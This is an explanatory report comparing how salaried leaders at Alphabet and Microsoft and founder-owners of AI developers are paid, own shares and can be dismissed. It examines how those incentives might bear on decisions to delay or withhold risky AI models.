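# Salaried AI Leaders at Alphabet and Microsoft Compared with Founder-Owners: Pay, Ownership and Safety Decisions

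## The leaders compared and the terms needed

Does a leader paid in salary and stock by a listed company face different pressure over a risky AI model from a founder who owns much of the company? A small number of executives decide how fast their companies build frontier models (the most capable AI systems of the day) and whether to withhold a finished model because it could do harm. Some are employees of listed companies who receive most of their pay in shares and have someone above them who can dismiss them. Others founded the company they lead and kept a large part of its shares or votes.

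Either a salaried leader or a founder-owner could be the more cautious about safety. An employee who fears being fired after a bad quarter might rush to release a model. But the same employee, if already wealthy and without a founding stake to grow, might see little reason to take the risk. A founder whom nobody can dismiss can accept losses for the sake of safety, but can also ignore a colleague who objects. Deciding which of these accounts is right requires facts about particular people and contracts, and a few terms from corporate finance.

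### Who holds which post

Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. He joined Google in 2004, six years after Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded it. Satya Nadella joined Microsoft in 1992, became its chief executive in 2014 and now also chairs its board.

Demis Hassabis co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. He gave up the title of chief executive of the laboratory in August 2026 and is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He also still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has been a researcher at DeepMind for 13 years, runs the laboratory as senior vice president. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu would oversee the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app, and would report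 to Pichai. Hassabis has an advisory role, so on paper a decision to hold back a Gemini model now goes from Kavukcuoglu to Pichai.

Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, is an executive vice president of Microsoft and chief executive of Microsoft AI, a division rather than a separate company. His remit has narrowed since he arrived in 2024, when Nadella put him in charge of the consumer products: the Copilot assistant, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser (*Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*). In March 2026 Jacob Andreou, who reports directly to Nadella, took over Copilot, while Suleyman kept responsibility for the models. *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, by Nadella and Suleyman, describes Suleyman's job as leading the company's work on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities) and supplying Microsoft with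 frontier models over the next five years. Suleyman also reports to Nadella.

Later coverage makes Suleyman's role slightly less clear. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, named Ali Farhadi, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, as the leader of Microsoft's Superintelligence team. But Farhadi had joined in the spring to work under Suleyman, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence*. Most likely, Farhadi runs the team and Suleyman runs the division that includes it. Suleyman was still Microsoft's AI chief in late November, when Abhijith M B (2026), in *Really, really nervous*, reported his warning that AI improving AI is a dangerous capability.

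Among the founders, Elon Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company. His AI developer, xAI, merged with the social network X, and SpaceX then acquired the combined business, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX went public in June 2026. Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021 and is its chief executive. Anthropic went public in November 2026. Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook, now called Meta, and is its chief executive. Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and is its chief executive. OpenAI has not gone public.

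The leaders' statements about danger do not differ consistently between employees and founders. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reported in September that Suleyman wants the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety. *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (Compton, 2026) reported Nadella's call for human oversight in the same week that Altman was giving safety as a reason to delay OpenAI's listing. Any effect of pay and ownership therefore has to show in what the leaders do.

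### Acting through somebody else

The principal-agent problem in economics arises when one person (the principal) needs another (the agent) to do a job, the two want somewhat different things, and the principal cannot watch everything the agent does. For example, a woman is selling her house through an estate agent on a 2% commission and receives an offer. Waiting another month would probably bring $10,000 more, of which the seller would keep $9,800 and the agent $200. The agent would have to spend that month showing visitors round, and so has good reason to recommend the current offer. The seller doesn't know the local market, so she can't easily tell whether the advice is honest.

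A hired chief executive works for shareholders much as an estate agent works for a seller, with a board of directors monitoring the executive. Shareholders can give the executive a larger share of the result, which is the purpose of stock pay, and they can keep the power to hire somebody else. A founder who owns much of the company is more like a seller who handles the sale herself, so her interests are closer to those of the other shareholders. Their interests still differ if she owns a minority of the shares, because she is then spending mostly other people's money.

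Now suppose the house has a leaking gas pipe. An explosion after the sale would hurt the family next door, and neither the seller nor the estate agent would bear the full loss. An owner selling without an agent has no principal-agent problem, but she is just as tempted to keep quiet about the pipe. A dangerous AI model is similar, since much of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in the company that released it. Tying a leader's wealth to the share price makes the leader more faithful to shareholders, but more careful about everyone else only to the extent that harming them would lower the share price through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

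### Stock, votes and safety rules

Listed companies pay their senior employees largely in promises of shares. A restricted stock unit is a promise of one share, which the company delivers if the employee still works there on a set date. A performance stock unit is a promise of a number of shares that depends on measured results, such as how the company's stock has performed against its rivals'. Promised shares vest when they become the employee's own.

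Such promises could affect an executive's decision about a model. In a hypothetical case, she receives 4,000 restricted stock units that vest in equal parts over four years, and the share price stays at $100. After one year she has 1,000 shares. If she then resigns in protest at a release she thinks is unsafe, she ordinarily forfeits the other 3,000, worth $300,000. Performance stock units can also give her a financial reason not to delay a release. If her contract promises 4,000 shares for hitting a target, 8,000 for beating it by a wide margin and none for missing it badly, a delay that lowers the measured result leaves her with fewer shares. If investors dislike the delay, each of those shares is also worth less. The strength of this pressure depends on the size of the award relative to what she already owns, and on which results the contract counts.

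A person's economic stake is the share of the company's value they own, and their voting power is the share of shareholder votes they can cast. The two are equal when every share has one vote, but they can differ when a company has dual-class shares. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that outside investors in such companies buy ordinary shares while a few insiders, most often the founders, keep a majority of the votes. For example, in a company with 100 million shares, the founder might hold 15 million shares with ten votes each, and the public 85 million with one vote each. The founder's economic stake is 15%, but the founder has 150 million of the 235 million votes, or about 64%. The founder therefore bears 15% of any loss in the company's value but can outvote all the other shareholders combined.

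This arrangement used to be unusual. Among companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 41% had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures that Lichtenberg took from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Pension funds and other large investors have opposed the trend. Their association, the Council of Institutional Investors, wrote to Musk and the SpaceX board in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). It argued that votes should match the money at risk, because a single class of stock keeps directors accountable to every shareholder, while unequal votes entrench managers and damage value over the longer term. It asked that any unequal votes lapse within seven years.

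Ritter's numbers are in tension with the point about value. Ritter compared technology companies that have listed since 1980 with similar stocks. Three years after listing, the dual-class companies had outperformed those stocks by about 19 percentage points, while the single-class companies had underperformed by 2.4. But the investors have a period longer than three years in mind, and perhaps only companies with excellent prospects can get the public to accept weak voting rights. Good shareholder returns are also not evidence about the gas pipe.

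A safety framework is a set of rules, published by an AI developer, that states which dangerous capabilities require safeguards, delay or a halt. A typical framework names a capability, such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon, describes tests for it, and lists the protections a model needs before release if it scores too high on those tests. People still have to interpret ambiguous test results, judge whether the protections are good enough, and decide whether to amend the framework when it would delay or prevent a launch. If pay or share prices distort safety decisions, they are likely to do so in these judgements.

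### Three questions to keep apart

A salaried leader gets their stake from employment awards and can be dismissed by others. A founder-owner leads a company they founded and holds a large founding stake, controlling votes, or both. Suleyman and Kavukcuoglu are division heads, salaried leaders who each run the AI unit inside a larger company and report to its chief executive.

These labels are handy, but they combine three separate matters: how much of the company the leader owns, who can dismiss the leader, and whether the company is publicly traded.

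| Leader | What the leader owns | Who can dismiss the leader | Stock market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pichai | Stock from employment awards | Alphabet's board | Listed |
| Nadella | Stock from employment awards | Microsoft's board | Listed |
| Hassabis | Employment awards; no founding stake in Alphabet | Alphabet's leadership | Unit of a listed company |
| Kavukcuoglu | Employment awards; no founding stake in Alphabet | Pichai | Unit of a listed company |
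| Suleyman | Employment awards; no founding stake in Microsoft | Nadella | Unit of a listed company |
| Musk | Large founding stake | Nobody but Musk | Listed |
| Zuckerberg | Large founding stake | Nobody, in practice, against his own votes | Listed |
| Amodei | Founding stake, most of it pledged away | A board whose majority a trust elects | Listed |
| Altman | No direct stake | A board under a nonprofit | Not listed |

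The stock market column barely separates the two groups. At the start of 2026, xAI and Anthropic were both private, and "public company against founder's company" was a fair shorthand, except that Meta was both. By December, only OpenAI was still private.

Zuckerberg and Musk show that a founder can control a listed company. Zuckerberg owns a modest fraction of Meta but casts most of its votes, as *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026) describes. At SpaceX, only the holders of the ten-vote shares can remove Musk from his posts, and Musk holds most of those shares. Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) concluded that only Musk can remove himself. Stock exchange rules also treat SpaceX as a "controlled company", which excuses it from having a majority of independent directors. Both companies' shares trade daily, so angry investors can sell.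 Selling lowers the founder's paper fortune and makes it more expensive to raise money or pay engineers in stock, but it cannot remove him from his job.

The same person can fall into different categories at different companies. Musk also runs the carmaker Tesla, where he has far less voting power than at SpaceX. In early 2024 he wrote that he wanted about a quarter of Tesla's votes before building it into a leader in AI, enough for influence but "not so much that I can't be overturned". SpaceX's share structure has no such limit. Hassabis and Suleyman have both founded companies, but they now work for companies that other people founded.

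Leaders within each group also differ. Microsoft has one class of shares, so ordinary investors elect the board that can dismiss Nadella. Alphabet has several classes, and its founders, Page and Brin, still hold shares that carry ten votes each, which gives them great weight in choosing the directors who can dismiss Pichai. Others can dismiss Amodei even though he is a founder-owner, because he shares Anthropic's founder votes with six co-founders and an outside trust picks most of the board.

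Altman fits neither group neatly. He co-founded OpenAI and leads it, but he holds no direct equity, only what he called a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment in Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran. A nonprofit governs the company. He therefore has a founder's standing but not the wealth or votes that founders usually get from their shares, and he can lose his job, as Pichai can. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, reported that Altman now regrets turning down stock, because people distrusted a motive they could not recognise. Asked whether he does the job for power, he replied that this "would be closer to true", and he said he wanted to do the most interesting work in the world and leave a mark. Motives of that kind cannot be inferred from shareholdings, and there is no reason to think that only Altman has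 them.

Some insiders think that a listing changes how a company behaves. Altman said in September 2026 that, with everything happening on safety, this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Jeff Dean, who left his post as Google's chief scientist in August to co-found a research company, said that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Both men had an interest in saying so, since Dean was launching a private venture and Altman was explaining a delay. Altman also insists that a listed OpenAI would still put its mission first. When asked what happens if the share price drops over missed profit targets, he answered, "Then it falls." Investors will not be able to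 hold him to that until 2027 at the earliest.

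## How Pichai and Nadella are paid

Alphabet and Microsoft both pay their chief executives mostly in stock, and much of that stock depends on results. For Pichai, the performance-based part depends on the return on Alphabet's shares and the growth of its self-driving car and delivery drone subsidiaries. For Nadella, it depends on annual results across Microsoft's businesses. This difference affects what each man would lose if he held back an AI model.

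### Pichai's award of March 2026

Alphabet grants Pichai stock about once every three years. A board committee approved the latest award on 4 March 2026, and Alphabet's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) sets out the terms. (US listed companies use an 8-K to report important events between their regular accounts.) His salary is $2 million a year, the same as in 2020, and he cannot earn an annual bonus.

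The simplest part of the award is $84 million of restricted stock units. Alphabet converted the dollar amount into shares at the average price for February 2026. One twelfth vested in March, and the rest vests monthly until January 2029, in portions worth about $2.3 million each at the grant price.

The performance stock units have a target value of $126 million. Half depend on Alphabet's total shareholder return over 2026 and 2027, and half on its return from 2026 through 2028. Pichai receives between zero and twice the target number of shares, depending on how Alphabet's return compares with those of the companies in the S&P 100, an index of about 100 of the largest US listed companies.

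The award also includes units in Waymo, the self-driving car company, with a target value of about $130 million, and in Wing, the drone-delivery company, with a target value of $45 million. Neither subsidiary's shares trade on a stock exchange, so each company's standard valuation method determines a unit's value. After three years Pichai gets up to twice the target number of units, depending on how much the value of one unit has risen, or none if it hasn't risen.

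Headlines put the whole package at $692 million. That is the largest payout from every part, at grant-date prices, plus three years' salary.

| Part | What it depends on | Minimum | Target | Maximum | Share of target total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted stock | Staying employed | $84m | $84m | $84m | 21% |
| Performance stock | Alphabet's return relative to the S&P 100 | $0 | $126m | $252m | 32% |
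| Waymo units | Growth in Waymo's value per unit | $0 | $130m | $260m | 33% |
| Wing units | Growth in Wing's value per unit | $0 | $45m | $90m | 12% |
| Salary | Staying employed | $6m | $6m | $6m | 2% |
| Total | | $90m | $391m | $692m | 100% |

The target total of $391 million, or about $130 million a year, is a better guide to Pichai's pay than the headline figure of $692 million. His pay could also exceed $692 million, because the contract caps the number of shares and units but not their value. If Alphabet's share price doubled and the performance stock paid out in full, that stock alone would be worth $504 million. The Waymo units can pay out at twice the target only if their value has risen, so they would then be worth more than $260 million. A fall in Alphabet's share price would reduce even the $84 million that looks guaranteed.

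Stock units in Waymo, the self-driving car business, and Wing, the drone business, make up 45% of Pichai's package at target and just over half at the maximum. The target for Alphabet stock has stayed at $210 million since 2022, so the Waymo and Wing units, which add $175 million, account for all of the award's 83% growth. The directors added this large reward for cars and drones in the years when Gemini became central to Google's business.

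The committee said it wanted to encourage Pichai to concentrate on Alphabet's "later stage Other Bets", its term for the more mature ventures outside Google. It added that the full board would keep active oversight of important matters at Waymo and Wing. Presumably the directors worried that a chief executive with units in both subsidiaries might steer too much of the group's money towards them, which would suggest that they expect pay to influence his decisions.

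No part of the award depends directly on Gemini's users, revenue or test scores. Gemini affects Pichai's pay through Alphabet's share price, which determines the value of the other 54% of the package, excluding salary. A disappointing year for Gemini could reduce the value of his Alphabet stock without affecting his Waymo and Wing units. His pay is therefore still tied to the race to release models, but less closely.

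By early December 2026, 11 of the 36 portions of Pichai's restricted stock had vested. If he then resigned to protest a launch on safety grounds, he would ordinarily forfeit the other 25, worth about $58 million at the grant price, and performance awards with a combined target of $301 million.

If Alphabet fired Pichai without cause, he could still receive part of his performance awards, in proportion to the time he had served. The payout would depend on actual results at the end of each period. Halfway through a three-year period, he would get roughly half of what he would otherwise have earned. The same applies if he resigns for "good reason", which contracts of this kind usually define as a change such as a demotion or a pay cut. If he were fired for cause, which normally means serious misconduct, he would lose everything that had not yet vested. Pichai would therefore lose more by resigning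 over an unsafe model than by refusing to approve it until the board fired him. How much either loss would matter to him also depends on the shares he already owns.

### What a relative return rewards

Companies compare their return with an index so that executives aren't rewarded just because the whole market rose. The comparison could also affect a decision to delay a model. If Alphabet alone delays and its share price falls as a result, its return drops relative to the other companies in the index and Pichai receives fewer shares. If its rivals delay too, their returns may also fall, and Alphabet might keep its ranking. This is an inference from the formula, and there is no evidence that Pichai reasons this way.

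The inference is also weaker because most companies in the S&P 100 don't develop AI. The index includes Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, but also dozens of banks, drug makers, retailers and industrial companies that would not be slowed down by an agreement among AI developers to wait.

In a made-up example, a company ranked 50th out of 100 earns the target number of shares, one ranked 25th or better earns double, and the payout rises in a straight line between those ranks. Alphabet is on course to finish 20th in this example, which would give Pichai $252 million of stock at the grant price. Fifteen companies with little connection to AI and three that build AI models trail it by no more than ten percentage points.

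Now a delay takes ten points off Alphabet's return. If Alphabet delays alone, all 18 companies overtake it, so it finishes 38th and the payout falls to about $186 million. If the three AI developers also delay and lose ten points, they stay behind Alphabet, but the other 15 companies still overtake it. Alphabet then finishes 35th, and the payout is about $202 million. The shared delay saves Pichai only about $15 million of the $65 million he would lose if Alphabet delayed alone. An index made up entirely of AI developers would have protected him far better in a shared delay.

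Some important rivals are outside the index. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were private when the performance period began, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot aren't eligible for an index of American companies. If Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all waited while OpenAI and Anthropic carried on, Alphabet could lose customers to those two companies, and its rank would then fall against the banks and retailers in the index. Alphabet might recover some of the loss through its investment in Anthropic.

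A shared slowdown might even help Alphabet's return. The large developers spend heavily on data centres, and shareholders who think the spending is excessive might welcome a pause. Alphabet's return could also overtake those of chip makers whose sales depend on that spending. So the performance stock gives Pichai a financial reason not to delay alone if investors would punish the delay, but it is hard to predict whether he would gain or lose from a joint delay.

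The formula compares returns over two or three whole years, which probably gives Pichai more freedom than the choice of index does. If Alphabet withheld a model for three months in 2026 and its shares recovered by the end of 2027, neither half of the performance stock would pay out less. A delay late in 2027 would be riskier for him, because the share price might not recover before the shorter period ended. It would still have another year to recover before the longer period ended in 2028.

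### Nadella's yearly targets

Microsoft reported pay of $90.6 million for Nadella in fiscal 2026, which ended in June. The company filed its proxy statement on 21 October (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board*), and shareholders vote on executive pay at the annual meeting on 8 December. The vote is advisory, so the board can keep the package even if shareholders reject it.

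Nadella's total pay was about 6% lower than the year before. *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'* (Constantin, 2026), citing The Information, reported that a 5% fall in Xbox content revenue had reduced his cash bonus. Every other part of the business met or beat its targets, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella*. Xbox probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because Nadella's pay fell by nearly $6 million and his cash bonus in fiscal 2025 was only $9.5 million. The bonus would have had to shrink by about 60% to explain the drop alone.

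Windows Central put Nadella's total pay for fiscal 2025 at $96.5 million, of which about $84 million (87%) was stock, $9.5 million was the cash bonus and $2.5 million was salary. Microsoft's pay committee had set a target of $50 million for his annual stock award and granted all of it as performance stock, so unlike Pichai, he gets no new shares merely for staying. The $84 million is higher than the target because US companies report an accounting value for performance stock, which reflects the share price and the probable payout at the time the award counts as granted.

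Microsoft's performance stock has depended on business results, such as cloud revenue, with an adjustment for how the company's total shareholder return compares with that of the S&P 500. Nadella's cash bonus depends mainly on the year's financial results and partly on the directors' judgement of his performance.

Unlike a relative return, a revenue target fixed in dollars does not take into account how rivals perform in a slowdown. Suppose Microsoft's directors set a target of $200 billion in cloud revenue, and every major developer then agrees to stop training larger models for a year. Customers rent less computing power than expected, and Microsoft's cloud revenue comes in at $190 billion. Nadella misses the target by 5%, even if Google and Amazon miss theirs by 10%. The directors could lower later targets to allow for the pause, so the effect on his pay might not last.

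Nadella would give up relatively little revenue by delaying a model built by Suleyman's division, because many of Microsoft's cloud customers would use models from OpenAI or other developers instead. He has more at stake if Microsoft stops selling access to another company's popular model, or if the whole industry slows down. Pichai has more to lose from delaying his company's own models, since Google relies on Gemini across its products.

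Nadella's reported pay also responds slowly to the stock market. Microsoft's shares rose 3% in the 12 months before the October filing, while the S&P 500 rose 15%, according to Multiplayer.it. The 6% cut in his reported pay looks mild by comparison. The reported total differs from what he actually receives, because his outstanding performance stock can still produce fewer shares than estimated in the accounts, and a weak share price makes each share worth less.

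### Security as a measure of performance

Microsoft has tied executive pay to one kind of safety, the security of its own systems. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for senior US officials. A US government review board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. That May, Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. A month later Brad Smith, the company's president, told Congress that from July 2024 security would count for one third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus.

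The new measure came too late to affect Nadella's bonus for fiscal 2024, which ended in June. Nadella asked the board to depart from the usual formula and pay him less, to reflect his personal responsibility for security. The board agreed, and his bonus was $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million.

The reduction was half of Nadella's bonus but only about 7% of his pay for the year. His total pay still rose from $48.5 million to $79 million because the value of his stock awards grew so much. He asked for the reduction himself, after a public inquiry that had embarrassed the company. It may have helped convince Microsoft's staff that security now came first. But it was a small financial penalty for a serious failure, and it is poor evidence that a chief executive who didn't ask for a penalty would have faced one.

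The permanent measure affects even less of Nadella's pay. His whole cash bonus in fiscal 2025 was $9.5 million. Even if it had depended entirely on the directors' view of his individual performance, the measure's one-third share would have been $3.2 million, or about 3% of his pay. Financial results decide much of the bonus, so the actual amount must be lower.

Still, the episode weakens the common objection that executives can't be paid for safety because nobody can measure it. Security is hard to measure too, since a year without a known break-in may reflect good defences, good luck or an undetected intruder. Microsoft's directors used their judgement instead of a formula. A board could assess a chief executive's conduct under the company's safety framework in the same way. Directors could ask whether tests for a dangerous capability were finished before launch, whether the promised protections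 were in place, and whether anyone weakened the rules to meet a deadline.

Shareholders also had a plain interest in fixing Microsoft's security, because the victims of the 2023 intrusion were its customers and the US government could have taken its business elsewhere. AI safety often lacks this commercial incentive, since a person harmed by a terrorist who used an AI model may never have bought anything from the model's developer.

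Security and AI safety overlap somewhat. Thieves who steal a frontier model can remove its protections, so a bonus for good security gives executives a reason to guard their models. But it doesn't encourage them to withhold a model that they could protect from theft but that would be dangerous in customers' hands.

### AI safety in the two contracts

None of the conditions Alphabet lists for Pichai's award concerns AI safety. Whether he followed Google's safety framework strictly or persuaded colleagues to relax it, the number of shares he received would change only if his decision affected his employment, Alphabet's return or the value of Waymo and Wing. He also cannot earn an annual bonus, so Alphabet's directors can't adjust one as Microsoft's board did in 2024. They could express disapproval through his next stock award, but on the usual cycle that won't come until about 2029.

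Alphabet's board handles AI risk separately from pay. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), board chair John Hennessy wrote that directors were actively overseeing the company's approach to responsible AI. In October 2025 the board created a Risk and Compliance Committee, which examines legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. A separate leadership and compensation committee sets Pichai's award. The two committees can confer, and the full board reviews risks that a committee refers to it, but a warning from the risk committee has no automatic effect on Pichai's pay.

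At the front of Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024* (2024), Nadella told shareholders that the company "will only succeed if the world is fundamentally succeeding", and that it was working to mitigate AI's risks. This statement is not a term of his contract. News coverage of the 2026 proxy statement attributes the change in his pay to Xbox and mentions no measure of AI safety. However, short news stories could easily omit a minor part of the bonus, and Microsoft's directors can consider AI safety when they judge Nadella's individual performance, even if it is not listed separately.

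Neither company can count on US clawback rules, which govern taking back pay that executives have already received, to deal with an unsafe release, because the rules apply to accounting errors. Both companies list their shares on Nasdaq, which has required a policy for recovering pay after such errors since 2023. If a company has to correct its accounts, it must recover any excess that executives received in the previous three financial years because of the wrong figures, even if the executives did nothing wrong. The rule covers awards that depend on total shareholder return, including Pichai's performance stock, but not restricted stock that vests with time alone.

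Suppose a model helps someone carry out an attack a year after its release. The developer's accounts for the launch year were accurate, so the Nasdaq rule requires no repayment. A company may adopt a wider policy that covers misconduct, but an honest misjudgement about a model would not usually count. Alphabet can cancel Pichai's unvested stock if it dismisses him for cause, but such a misjudgement would not usually be cause either. He would ordinarily keep any shares that vested before anyone discovered the harm.

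### Work that pay does not measure

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) why a bonus for one task can damage another. One example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but curiosity badly. A teacher paid this way will spend more time on the tested skills and less on everything else, and the school may be worse off than if it had paid a flat salary.

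Their model shows how strong a bonus should be when an employer can measure only one of two tasks. Leaving aside the employee's dislike of an uncertain income, the best bonus for each extra unit of measured work is

b = V₁ − k × V₂

where V₁ is what a unit of the measured work is worth to the employer, V₂ is what a unit of the unmeasured work is worth, and k is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces.

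When effort on a task a company can measure displaces work it can't, the bonus for the measured task should be smaller the more valuable the displaced work is. Suppose a company can measure sales but not safety work, a unit of sales effort is worth $10 to shareholders, a unit of safety work is worth $8, and each extra unit of sales effort displaces half a unit of safety work. The best bonus per unit of sales effort is then $10 − 0.5 × $8, or $6. If a unit of safety work were worth $20, the best bonus would be zero, and the company should pay a flat salary.

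The employer in this calculation counts only its own losses. Suppose each unit of safety work is worth $8 to shareholders and another $12 to people outside the company who would be hurt by an accident. Shareholders will still choose a bonus of $6, but if the outsiders' losses counted too, the right bonus would be zero. Like the house seller who keeps quiet about the gas pipe, a pay committee that served its shareholders perfectly would ignore the harm to others, so it would still reward sales too strongly from everyone else's point of view.

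How far this applies to Pichai and Nadella depends first on whether safety competes with commercial success. Often it doesn't. Businesses want models that keep data private and don't make things up, so work on reliability can increase sales. In the formula, k is then negative, and a stronger commercial bonus produces more of that work. Safety and commercial success conflict more over rare and severe dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, because testing for them takes weeks and few customers would notice if it were skipped.

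Pichai's performance stock is also a much broader measure than the teacher's test scores. Lawsuits, regulation and lost customers can all lower Alphabet's share price, so the price already reflects some of the value of safety work, but not dangers that investors haven't heard of. Nadella's revenue targets are closer to test scores because they count current sales and leave out liabilities that may come later. The stock he already owns partly offsets this.

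Holmström and Milgrom also assumed that people do some unmeasured work without a bonus, because they enjoy it or think it right. A chief executive who fears a catastrophe may spend heavily on safety whatever his contract rewards, and one who is already very rich may care little about another $50 million. Their model predicts the direction of a bonus's effect, but not how large that effect is for Pichai or Nadella.

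The theory suggests two fixes. A board could add safety to what it rewards, as Microsoft did with security, or it could weaken the commercial rewards and pay more in stock that vests over time. Adding a safety measure brings back the original problem. If directors reward the number of tests a model passes, executives have a reason to prefer tests it will pass. Time-vested stock avoids that problem, but Pichai's $84 million of restricted stock still gains value whenever Alphabet's share price rises, so it also rewards a launch that investors like.

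## What Hassabis and Suleyman stand to gain

US rules require Alphabet and Microsoft to publish the terms of Pichai's and Nadella's pay, but not those of Demis Hassabis or Mustafa Suleyman, who have had far more to do with building the models. The public evidence about Hassabis's and Suleyman's finances consists of two past deals and a few filings that don't name them. There is more evidence about what else they want.

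### Why nobody publishes their pay

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, requires listed companies to disclose individual pay only for named executive officers. These are normally the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the three other highest-paid executive officers. An executive officer runs a principal business unit or function, or makes policy for the whole company. An employee who is not an executive officer can earn more than the chief executive without appearing in the pay tables.

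Alphabet listed five executive officers as of 6 April 2026: Pichai, finance chief Anat Ashkenazi, president Ruth Porat, sales chief Philipp Schindler and chief legal officer Kent Walker. Hassabis wasn't on the list, though he was still chief executive of Google DeepMind at the time. Microsoft's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), lists six as of 29 July, including the heads of marketing and human resources but not Suleyman. He may be left out because his division isn't one of the three business segments in which Microsoft reports its results.

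Investors can therefore look up what Alphabet pays the executive in charge of selling its advertising, and what it pays Walker, whose job includes overseeing the teams responsible for "responsible AI development". They can't look up what it paid Hassabis, who is in charge of Gemini. Executive officers must also report trades in their company's shares within two business days. That rule doesn't cover Hassabis or Suleyman, so investors can't look up their shareholdings either.

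In 2006 the SEC proposed closing this gap by requiring companies to disclose the pay of up to three employees who earned more than the named officers. Media companies objected, and the press called it the "Katie Couric rule" after a highly paid news presenter. The SEC then suggested a narrower version, for employees with real influence over company policy, which might well have covered the head of an AI laboratory, but it never adopted either version.

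Hassabis could still appear in Alphabet's next proxy statement, due in spring 2027, because he is now the parent company's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu could too, as the laboratory's new head. But Alphabet may decide that neither man makes policy for the whole group and leave them both out.

The best available comparison for Suleyman's pay is Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who also ranks just below Nadella. Smith received almost $28.3 million in fiscal 2025, of which $23.7 million was stock, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s Top Lawyer Smith Nets 20% Bump in Compensation* (2025). This gives a rough idea of what Microsoft pays at that level, but Suleyman could be paid more, because companies have bid much more fiercely for people who can build frontier models than for lawyers. Websites that quote a "net worth" for Hassabis or Suleyman are guessing, because they have no access to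 either man's contract.

### The DeepMind and Inflection deals

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 without announcing a price. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) put it at about $500 million, and other accounts go as high as $650 million. Nobody has published how the three founders, Hassabis, Suleyman and Shane Legg, split the money with their investors. Each 10% of the company would have been worth $50 million to $65 million before tax, so even a modest stake would have made a founder rich.

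The sale also ended their founding stakes. If Gemini makes Alphabet more valuable, Hassabis gains only through whatever Alphabet shares he holds. He told Fortune that the founders knew they were "sort of underselling", and he turned down a higher offer from Zuckerberg. He said he cared most about the mission, and Google had the computing power to speed it up. People often recall their motives too favorably after 12 years, but his refusal of a higher bid is better evidence than his statement. It shows that he put computing power ahead of some extra money, when either offer would have made him wealthy.

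Suleyman's second deal is harder to interpret. He co-founded the AI developer Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff. Press reports at the time said Microsoft also paid Inflection about $650 million, roughly $620 million of it to license Inflection's models and the rest for a promise not to sue over the hiring.

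Microsoft paid that money to Inflection, and Suleyman's share of it, if any, is unknown. His share may have been small, because Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion, more than twice what Microsoft paid, and start-up investors usually have a right to get their money back before founders receive anything when a company is sold. Inflection survived as a company, however, so those rights may not have applied. The stock that Microsoft promised Suleyman for joining could easily have been worth more to him than the licence fee, but Microsoft has never disclosed it.

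Hoffman was on both sides of the transaction because he had been a Microsoft director since 2017. He will leave at the annual meeting on 8 December, as Constantin reported, so Suleyman will lose a former business partner on the board that supervises Nadella.

### British accounts and Isomorphic Labs

British private companies have to file accounts on a public register, but these may not reveal the pay that the American rules leave undisclosed. DeepMind's British company must give the total pay of its directors and, once that total reaches £200,000, the amount for the highest-paid one, but it doesn't have to name that person. An unlisted company can also leave out the value of shares that directors receive and state only how many directors received some. If most of a director's pay is Alphabet stock, the published figure could miss most of it. The accounts also include Hassabis's pay only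 for periods when he was legally a director of that company.

Hassabis might also have a financial interest in Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet created to turn DeepMind's work on proteins into drugs. It has since raised hundreds of millions of dollars from backers including Google. Hassabis told Fortune that it had about 17 drug programmes under way by February 2026. He runs the company, but whether he owns any of it is not public. Alphabet pays Pichai partly in Waymo and Wing units, so it would not be surprising if Hassabis had a similar award in Isomorphic.

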